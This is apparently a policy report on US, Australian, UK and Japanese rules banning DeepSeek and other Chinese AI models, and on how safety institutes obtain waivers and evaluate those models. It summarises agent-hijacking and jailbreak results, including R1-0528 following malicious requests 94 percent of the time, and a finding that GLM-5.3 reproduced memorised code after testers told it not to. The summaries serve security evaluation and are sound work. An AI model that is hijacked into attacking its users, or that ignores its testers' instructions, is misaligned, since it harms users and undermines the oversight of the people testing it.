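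All three officials have now issued orders against DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The orders define the excluded products differently, and the civilian order's definition is the broadest. It covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so a civilian agency can no longer assume that an American product built on DeepSeek's weights is outside the ban. The civilian order doesn't apply to national security systems, but a civilian team can't avoid the restrictions by moving its test to one, because the other two orders would apply there.

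It is unclear whether the civilian order covers weights that an agency runs on its own machines. Most of DHS's reasons concern the data that DeepSeek's own services collect, so they don't apply to a self-hosted copy. But IBTimes UK reports that DHS also warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and Crowell & Moring note that DHS named the company's free open-source models as the source of the threats. A safety institute would therefore be unwise to assume that the order doesn't cover downloaded weights. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't settle the question, because it took place about three months before Mullin signed the order.

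An agency can ask for an exception in writing. According to ExecutiveGov, the request must identify the order, describe the exception, name the product, justify the exception and outline other steps to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, then approves or denies it in writing. Section 1532 also provides for case-by-case waivers, but there the Secretary of Defense decides on waivers for his own department's tests. CAISI needs approval from an agency in another department, whose main work is protecting networks.

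NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* lists mission-critical need and national interest as justifications for an exception to the order, but news reports do not mention testing. The federal regulation behind such orders, reproduced in FindLaw's *Executive agency compliance with exclusion and removal orders*, is slightly more helpful to testers because it includes national security reviews and investigations among the matters of national interest that may warrant an exception. CAISI could also make a good case for mission-critical need, since it can hardly carry out the AI Action Plan's instructions on Chinese models without including DeepSeek.

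The Commerce Department does not have to request a new waiver for every model. The procurement rule *4.2305 Waivers* lets an agency request one for the whole agency, for specific actions, for a limited period, or for "other activities" that it identifies. The department could identify CAISI's evaluation programme as one of these activities and request a single waiver for all DeepSeek models, including future ones. If CISA agreed, CAISI would in effect have a standing exception.

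Reports disagree about when a request is due. ExecutiveGov gives a deadline of 60 days after the order was issued, which would have been 22 September 2026, four weeks before the public notice, though agencies presumably received the order in July. If that is correct, an agency that didn't apply in the summer may have to wait until DHS reviews the order, which it plans to do within a year. CyberScoop instead reports that agencies must submit requests 60 days in advance, in which case an agency can still apply but must plan about two months ahead. The procurement rule refers to requests for a period "before compliance with the order is practicable", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of agencies that need time to remove a product. A deadline soon after the order makes sense for those agencies, but little sense for an institute that will want to test models DeepSeek hasn't made yet.

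Contractors have less room under this order than under the Commerce email. They may not use DeepSeek's products to perform civilian contracts that contain the relevant clause, and they must report any such use they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). An institute therefore can't avoid the order by paying an outside laboratory to run the test on private machines. It would need an exception that covers the laboratory as well.

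### The No Adversarial AI Act

Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters and members of the House select committee announced the No Adversarial AI Act on 25 June 2025 (Akin, *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act*, 2025). Two months later, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) proposed adding the bill to the defence act. Under the bill, the council that recommends supply chain orders would also list AI from foreign adversaries, meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. OMB would publish the list, and the council would update it at least every 180 days.

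Although the section is headed as a prohibition, it would only require agency heads to "review and consider" the listed products for exclusion and removal. A head who decided to exclude a product could approve exceptions for research, for "evaluation, training, testing, or analysis", for counterterrorism or counterintelligence, or to protect mission-critical functions. The head would have to conclude that the use was necessary and notify OMB, the Senate homeland security committee, and the House oversight committee in writing.

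This exemption suits a safety institute better than the one in section 1532. The ground for testing does not include the words "needed for national security", so a study of a model's censorship or consumer safety would qualify as readily as a study of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on a request from CAISI, because "agency" here means the whole department, and nobody outside the department could refuse it. The Secretary has publicly promoted CAISI's findings on DeepSeek.

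Unlike section 1532, the bill's notice requirement would also let Congress see which agencies were using adversaries' models and why. A committee could then intervene if it saw an agency using "testing" as a cover for routine work. But the bill does not require agencies to mitigate risk. An agency head could approve a test on an ordinary office network and comply by sending two letters to Congress and one to OMB. Combining the bill's grounds for exemption and notice requirement with section 1532's duty to mitigate risk would be better than either text alone.

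The public list also has a weakness, because its wording, read literally, leaves out AI from private companies such as DeepSeek. The list is supposed to contain AI "produced or developed" by a foreign adversary, which the bill defines as a country. The bill has a separate term for companies, "foreign adversary entity", and uses it for the products that agencies must review. The drafters clearly intended the list to cover DeepSeek, but a court or a cautious lawyer might still ask why they used different terms.

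The bill doesn't appear to have become law. Congress enacted a narrower ban in section 1532 of the 2026 defence act, and DHS relied on the 2018 supply chain law when it acted against DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee were still calling for "durable rules" on Chinese AI in their joint report of November 2026. They also found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If they are right, any new rules will need to allow more demanding tests than agencies run now.

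The defence act for fiscal year 2027 was also unfinished in the autumn of 2026. The House passed its version 219 to 206 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate voted against opening debate on its own bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with a Senate committee's draft.

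The House cyber subcommittee's original proposals would not change section 1532. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dated May 2026, lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly, but no provision on Chinese models. Members may have added one later. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, mentions sourcing prohibitions and supply chain risk frameworks among the measures lawmakers were advancing. The waiver in section 1532 stands as Congress wrote it until both chambers agree on a text.

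### The Australian directions

South Australia's ruling on DeepSeek repeats much of the federal direction's wording and applies it to the state's agencies. It allows exemptions for a "legitimate business reason", which covers only national security and regulatory functions, including compliance and law enforcement. The use must be necessary for the function, and the exemption must have a time limit and include mitigations. The agency's chief executive or equivalent seeks the exemption through the state's Office of the Chief Information Officer.

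A safety institute would fit these grounds only in part, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI regulates anyone. An institute could argue that its tests are necessary for regulatory functions because regulators rely on its findings. It helps this argument that the ruling doesn't require the function to belong to the agency that uses the product, but a strict official could reply that advising a regulator isn't regulating.

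National security is the stronger ground for an exemption. Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons or attack power grids serves national security in the ordinary sense, but a safety institute might also reasonably want to measure how often the model gives wrong medical advice, which does not. An institute with a broad programme would therefore get exemptions for some of its tests and have to drop or redesign the others. South Australia probably took this ground from the federal direction, since Australian states leave most national security work to the federal government.

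Victoria's exemption is narrower and covers only law enforcement and regulatory functions, so a safety institute that wanted to test for national security dangers would not qualify. The head of the public body, or a delegate, approves the exemption after a risk and security assessment. Approval is quicker than in South Australia because the request stays within the body.

Victoria's guideline also lists precautions in unusual detail. Staff may install the product only on a separate government device with no access to official or classified information. They must keep the device away from sensitive conversations, log in with a generic email address, download mobile apps only from trusted stores and delete the product when they no longer need it. A qualified person must review the app's terms and permissions with each update. Staff must normally keep the app up to date, but they may stay on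 a particular version if their purpose requires it. Testing often does, because results from two versions aren't comparable.

Under one of the precautions, users may enter "only publicly-available information" into DeepSeek's app or website. This protects official data well and is sensible for a police officer who wants to see how the app works, but it prevents an institute from testing with unpublished questions. The institute would have to publish them first, which spoils them, or limit itself to public benchmarks.

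Both states' definitions exclude qualifying open models that run locally, so these narrow grounds matter mainly for tests of the app, the website and the API. Victorian agencies have another option. Under the state's public administration law, a body that intends to depart from the guideline must give written reasons to the head of the Department of Premier and Cabinet. The guideline doesn't require approval of those reasons, so an agency head could explain why a test is worthwhile and go ahead, at some political risk.

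### Testing a new DeepSeek model within a week

Suppose DeepSeek releases a new open-weight model and a government team wants its first results within a week. The team will run the weights on its own isolated machines, and it also wants to send some prompts to DeepSeek's API to check whether the hosted service behaves like the downloaded model. The table assumes that each text binds the team.

| Text | Who must approve | Ground the team could use | Record |
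|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law, if Congress extended it to DeepSeek | An official at the team's own agency | Security research | Documented measures to reduce risk |
| Section 1532 | The Secretary of Defense or a delegate | Evaluation or testing needed for national security | No set form; the Secretary must find the waiver necessary and mitigate risks as he sees fit |
| DHS order | CISA | Mission-critical function or national interest | Written request with justification and risk reduction; written decision |
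| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | The head of the department or agency | Evaluation, testing or analysis | Written notice to OMB and two committees |
| South Australia, weights only | Nobody, if the model meets the definition | None needed | Nothing specified, but mitigations must be in place |
| South Australia, API | The state's Office of the Chief Information Officer, at the agency head's request | National security, for some tests | Exemption with a time limit and mitigations |
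| Victoria, weights only | Nobody, if the model meets the definition | None needed | Nothing specified, but mitigations must be in place |
| Victoria, API | The head of the body or a delegate | Probably none | Risk and security assessment; listed precautions |
| Commerce email, as quoted | Nobody named | None stated | None stated |

In either Australian state, the team could download the weights on Monday and start work the same day. It would first only have to satisfy itself, and ideally its security office, that the model counts as open and that the machine is properly isolated. To use the API, a South Australian team would need a national security purpose and an answer from the Chief Information Officer's office within days. A Victorian team would probably have to leave out the API, or get its head to depart from the guideline and give reasons.

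Under section 1532, the team may already have its waiver if, before Monday, the Secretary had delegated the power and was treating the whole evaluation programme as one case. The team would then need only to confirm that the waiver covers the new model and that the agreed precautions are in place. If he had done neither, the team's request must go up through the department, and a week is very short for that. The Pentagon's separate supply chain order on DeepSeek adds another restriction, but the Secretary of Defense issued that order too, so his office could deal with both together.

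CAISI would have the most difficulty that week. Unless the Commerce Department already had an exception, it would have to justify the test to CISA and wait for a written decision, if CISA still accepts requests. If the 60 days' notice applies, the department would have had to ask almost two months before the model came out, when it might not have known that a new model was coming. A smaller difficulty is that the Commerce email, as quoted, doesn't name anyone who can approve a test, so the team would have to ask the department's security staff whether the email still applies.

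The No Adversarial AI Act would be the easiest of the American texts to satisfy after the release, because the Secretary of Commerce could sign an exception and send the notices on the same day. If the council's list names individual models, the team might not need an exception, because the council could take up to 180 days to add a new model and this one would be only a week old. If the list names developers, any existing exclusion of DeepSeek would cover the new model from the first day.

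An extended TikTok law would also allow a quick start if the agency had already set up its internal process and accepted that the work was security research. The team would write down its precautions and get someone in the agency to sign off on them. Approval should be straightforward for the tests of cyber skills. For the tests of slant, the team might have to argue that censorship in a model used by millions of people is a security matter, and an official who disagreed could refuse that part of the plan.

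Much of this work can happen before DeepSeek releases a new model, because the isolated machines, the rules for handling prompts and the reasons for testing hardly change from one model to the next. An agency could therefore request a waiver for its whole programme, limited to named staff and equipment, that automatically covers each new model. The procurement rule on supply chain orders seems to allow such a request, and nothing in section 1532 clearly forbids it. Approving officials may prefer to see each model first in case it brings a new danger, but they can instead keep the power to stop a test and require the team to report every download.

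## How governments have tested banned Chinese models

CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, and no public record shows that it requested or received an exemption from the Commerce Department's ban. It has also tested Moonshot AI's Kimi models and the GLM models of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. The table shows how the main federal rules applied to each developer at the time.

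| Models | Results published | Was the developer named in the Commerce email, section 1532 or the DHS order? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Yes, in the Commerce email |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Yes, in the Commerce email and, for the Defense Department, section 1532 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No |
| Kimi K3 (jointly with UK AISI) | 23 July 2026 | No |
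| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | No |

On the public record, only the DeepSeek evaluations are clear cases of a government testing a product it had forbidden its own staff to use. Agencies may have unpublished rules against Kimi or GLM. Z.ai is on the Entity List, but that list restricts what American firms may export to the company, not what federal staff may run. The other evaluations help explain the DeepSeek ones, because CAISI mostly used the same method and described it most fully for GLM-5.2.

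### The first DeepSeek evaluation

For its first report, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, but CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

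The size of the American lead depended heavily on the task. NIST reported that it was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, V3.1 scored 36.7 and Opus 4 scored 66.7, according to figures CAISI published in December 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 was barely behind, at 89.0 against 90.2.

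DeepSeek's models also improved quickly after the bans of early 2025. R1, the model that prompted the bans, scored 25.4 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. V3.1 scored 54.8. By that autumn, an official who still judged DeepSeek by R1 would have badly underestimated its abilities.

CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent, turning it against its user. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or stole login details. NIST gave the ratio in its announcement but not how often the attacks worked.

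The jailbreaking results are easier to interpret. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. With one common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges, 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models.

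These are good reasons for a company not to build an agent on DeepSeek without further protection. They are less relevant to most staff bans. Agencies wrote those bans to keep employees away from a chatbot, and an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo isn't running an agent with access to email and passwords.

For the censorship test, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in both English and Chinese, according to i-HLS, a security news site. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. i-HLS adds that NIST called the results preliminary and limited to specific testing conditions.

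CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. The evaluation of V4 Pro seven months later showed that this cost advantage had not lasted.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and censorship by language

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its results five weeks later. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Kimi's scores in CAISI's tests were better than that description suggests. Although both models scored 40.0 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench to V3.1's 36.7. Kimi also scored 93.1 on SMT 2025, a mathematics benchmark, narrowly beating GPT-5.

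The censorship results for Kimi are more informative than those for DeepSeek because CAISI separated them by language. It asked each question in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and calculated the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that the model's answers agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese, roughly as many as R1-0528, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A government that tested the model only in English would therefore have found little to worry about.

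CAISI had added questions since September, so these percentages aren't comparable with the first report's. They can't be compared with later figures either, because CAISI included no censorship results in its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and it did not explain why. The omission is unfortunate, because slanted output is one of the few complaints behind the bans that a tester can check with downloaded weights.

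### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026. It committed to nine benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. The benchmarks covered cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two used questions that aren't public. One of these, CAISI's own PortBench, requires the model to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

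CAISI then ran the weights on cloud-based Nvidia H200 and B200 data-centre chips. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it had downloaded Z.ai's and DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face and deployed them on "CAISI's own cloud-based servers". CAISI presumably rents the hardware and controls the software on it.

Next, CAISI applied DeepSeek's recommended settings for how much text the model can take in and produce, how random its word choices are, and what standing instructions it receives. CAISI set the model to think for as long as it could and let it keep access to its internal reasoning. Such choices can change the results. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplies, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. A tester could lower a model's score by leaving out such a prompt, either carelessly or to make a Chinese model look bad.

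CAISI also checked its own set-up, because a wrongly configured model will often still answer, only less well, and the tester may blame the model. It ran GPQA-Diamond, a public benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported. This is a sensible check, but GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so it would not reveal a fault that appears only when the model uses tools over many steps. V4 Pro fell furthest behind on such tasks. For GLM-5.2, CAISI added a mathematics competition as a second check, which doesn't test tool use either.

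For longer tasks, CAISI connected the model to Inspect, a testing program, and used its built-in agent, which lets a model reason, act and look at the result in turn. Every model had the same budget of weighted tokens. A token is a short piece of text, and CAISI counts each token the model writes in full, each new token it reads at 23 percent, and every token it reads, including repeats, at a further 2 percent. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million in total, of which 400,000 are new, therefore uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. The limit for PortBench and the cyber benchmark was one million.

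Finally, CAISI combined the scores by a method from educational testing, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight and converted the abilities to a scale on which a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task.

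V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By the formula, GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding at any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has an even chance of success on a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The table gives percentage scores on eight of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
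|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
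| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

CAISI concluded from the combined scores that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek used different benchmarks and reported results close to those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. V4 Pro equalled or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on one science test, but did much worse on PortBench, which DeepSeek could not have prepared for.

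I would trust CAISI's estimate more than DeepSeek's for that reason, but eight months is not a precise figure.

The cyber benchmark carried a fifth of the weight, but CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the benchmark's tasks and estimated its results on the rest. A single scale of ability also doesn't distinguish a model that is slightly worse at everything from one that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap between the two countries has stayed steadier.

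The cost result had reversed since 2025, when CAISI's first report found DeepSeek more expensive. CAISI looked for an American model similar to V4 Pro in ability and price, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point, with overall abilities like those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and cyber abilities like those of Opus 4.6 from February, which put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. Its weakest results were on difficult practical work. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, it scored 21.4 percent, compared with 40.7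 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

In its hijacking test, CAISI gave each model tasks in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained malicious instructions. For each model, CAISI used one set of cases to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured that attack's success on another set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to invent new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American models. Evidently, not all Chinese models are as insecure as CAISI found DeepSeek's to be in 2025.

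The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step as an agent. Testing only openly malicious requests would have made the model look safer than it was. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, although CAISI didn't score the answers for accuracy.

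When CAISI tested security and misuse, it left on the extra filters that American companies run alongside their closed models, but it tested GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 without any. This was reasonable, because a company that downloads the weights gets no such filters with them, but it means that some of the difference in results may come from the filters. When CAISI tested ability, it used versions of the American models with those filters switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

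Even a good result on refusals would be only mildly reassuring for an open-weight model. As CAISI acknowledges, anyone who hosts the weights can get around the safeguards, so a determined person could obtain at least as much as CAISI did in its tests.

The series has covered little chemistry so far. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale had already tested about 30 frontier models on it.

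### Kimi K3 and the single benchmark

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI published joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, but had used several for the other models.

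The institutes attributed their limited selection of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" and did not elaborate. One possible explanation is that they were working before the planned release of the model's weights. Unless Moonshot gave them the weights early, they must have used a copy on somebody else's servers, where testers have less control and may not want to send secret questions. But they ran some private tests as well as public ones, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. They did not mention a staff ban, and neither the Commerce email nor section 1532 names Moonshot, so there is no good reason to assume that a ban was the cause.

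The institutes pointed out that the small number of tasks makes the estimate less certain. The tasks also all concern V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and a model that is poor at attacking browsers might still be good at attacking other targets.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent earlier the same month, so a model's score can evidently shift by a few points between reports. That variation is too small to explain the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

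The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and its designers had built in a way through it, so a real company with a competent security team would be a harder target. Still, the institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access.

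### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It put the model about four months behind the leading American systems (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

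Private testers broadly agreed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial interest in stressing the dangers of open ones, but its estimate of the lag is close to CAISI's.

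The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 simulated attacks. It also found that the model repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to. Irregular warned that a test that only counts successes could miss this, The Straits Times reports. Most of CAISI's published scores count only successes.

Attackers can do harm with a model that isn't near the frontier. In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that they used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers more than a year and a half earlier.

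### What self-hosting cannot test

For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI did not query the models through DeepSeek's or Z.ai's API, or through outside companies that host them. It warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. TechRepublic reports that CAISI also ran the weights itself in the 2025 evaluation, but this can apply only to DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public.

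This protects the test questions, but it leaves out most of the concerns behind the bans. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, accused DeepSeek's app of sending Americans' data to China and making its users less secure, and accused the model of covertly censoring information. CAISI's method can test only the censorship accusation, because its servers run neither the app nor the company's data systems. To test the others, someone would have to install the app, monitor what it sends and reverse-engineer its code, and even then they couldn't see what happens to the data in China.

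Self-hosting also leaves out any filters that the developer runs on its own servers. If DeepSeek blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, the 94 percent figure overstates how easy its website is to misuse. Users of the website would also see more censorship than CAISI measured if DeepSeek filters out politically awkward answers.

Testers who host a model themselves can't be certain that they are running the version the company offers its customers. CAISI tested a compressed form of GLM-5.2, which stores each number in half as much memory as the original, because that "seems to be" the form that Z.ai serves. CAISI based this on a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public benchmarks to check that the compression had done no serious damage.

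CAISI's set-up is close to ideal, however, for a company that plans to download the weights, because the company would also run the model without the developer's filters. The House Homeland Security Committee found that businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, competitive and easy to customise.

Self-hosted weights would also be suited to searching for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. NIST lists such searches among CAISI's duties, but CAISI did not report one in its evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Ordinary benchmarks would be unlikely to find a backdoor, because their questions would have to contain the trigger by chance.

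### Whether CAISI needed an exemption

CAISI may never have needed an exemption from the Commerce ban. NIST may not have been among the bureaus that sent the email. The ban also applied to government-furnished equipment, and CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on cloud servers. But its staff presumably controlled those servers from official computers, which the email's wording would cover.

CAISI could also have had unpublished permission. The quoted email did not require the department to publish exemptions, and an informal message from a security officer might have been enough. The department was unlikely to discipline its staff for following the AI Action Plan, and Lutnick publicly supported the evaluation when it came out.

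This arrangement may work for CAISI, but a researcher in another bureau who wanted to test DeepSeek couldn't cite CAISI's exemption as a precedent, or copy its conditions, without knowing whether CAISI had an exemption.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, includes security results for DeepSeek V4 Pro that were not in the May evaluation. If the 2026 DHS order dates from 26 June, the earlier of its two reported dates, CAISI may have been running DeepSeek's weights while the order was in force. It might also have run the tests in April and kept the results for later. This doesn't show that CAISI broke a rule, since the order may not cover self-hosted weights and agencies had time to comply.

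### The Energy Department's laboratories

In August 2025, Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer at the Energy Department, said at a conference that staff could not download DeepSeek or enter the department's data into it. But the department had let two of its national laboratories study the model, according to FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs studied DeepSeek, and 'positives' may be approved*. Carper did not name the laboratories.

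The laboratories wanted to know how DeepSeek compared with the alternatives they already had. Carper described the studies as controlled, sanctioned and fully documented. "There's value in testing the open models", she said. She said the department's policy has no outright prohibitions but limits who may do what.

CAISI tests Chinese models to inform the public and other parts of government, while the laboratories were partly looking for something the department could use. They found some "positives", and Carper said the department might approve certain elements of the model, but didn't specify which. Testing a banned product can lead an agency to relax its ban. When a department tests with this aim, the people who hope to use the model shouldn't be the only ones who judge whether it is safe.

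Carper's account shows that a department can keep a ban for ordinary staff while letting a few researchers test the product under agreed conditions. It is too brief to show whether the arrangement worked well. She did not mention how long approval took, what the guardrails were, or whether the laboratories ran the weights themselves. Outsiders also can't easily look for the laboratories' results without knowing their names.

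### The United Kingdom and Japan

In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions excludes DeepSeek, while UK AISI tests Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. The pensions department's rule presumably doesn't bind UK AISI, which belongs to a different department. Because the pensions department holds the records of millions of benefit claimants, it also has a stronger reason for keeping its staff away from an outside chatbot than UK AISI has for avoiding downloaded weights.

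The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. It performed like Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short, narrow cyber tasks and like Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks. The institute therefore put it four to seven months behind the frontier. This fits CAISI's finding, although the two institutes work together and CAISI uses the British institute's testing software, so they could have made some of the same mistakes.

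The range is more useful than a single figure. A model four months behind on isolated tasks but seven months behind on long attacks probably helps a skilled attacker, who can plan the operation and leave parts of it to the model, more than a beginner who needs the model to do everything.

The institute had been testing such models for some time before it told the public. It called this its first public analysis of the gap, but compared the result with internal evaluations of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. DeepSeek released R1 and V3.1 in that period, though the institute did not say whether it had tested them. Published reports therefore don't cover everything governments have tested.

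Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026. It found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The weights were public by then, so the institute could test the model without Z.ai's permission and without relying on CAISI's figures from six weeks earlier.

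## When the banned developer is domestic: Anthropic and the US government in 2026

Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and test them, but Anthropic's Claude models are closed, so a government employee who wants to test one needs permission from both their employer and Anthropic. When CAISI measures what an American model can do, it also uses a version without the usual safety filters, which only the developer can supply. Even a ban that exempts testing can therefore stop an evaluation, because a company the government has just penalised may not want to help.

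The US government banned Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, after the company refused to let the military use Claude without two restrictions. This ban also had nothing to do with foreign control.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a special version of the model. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

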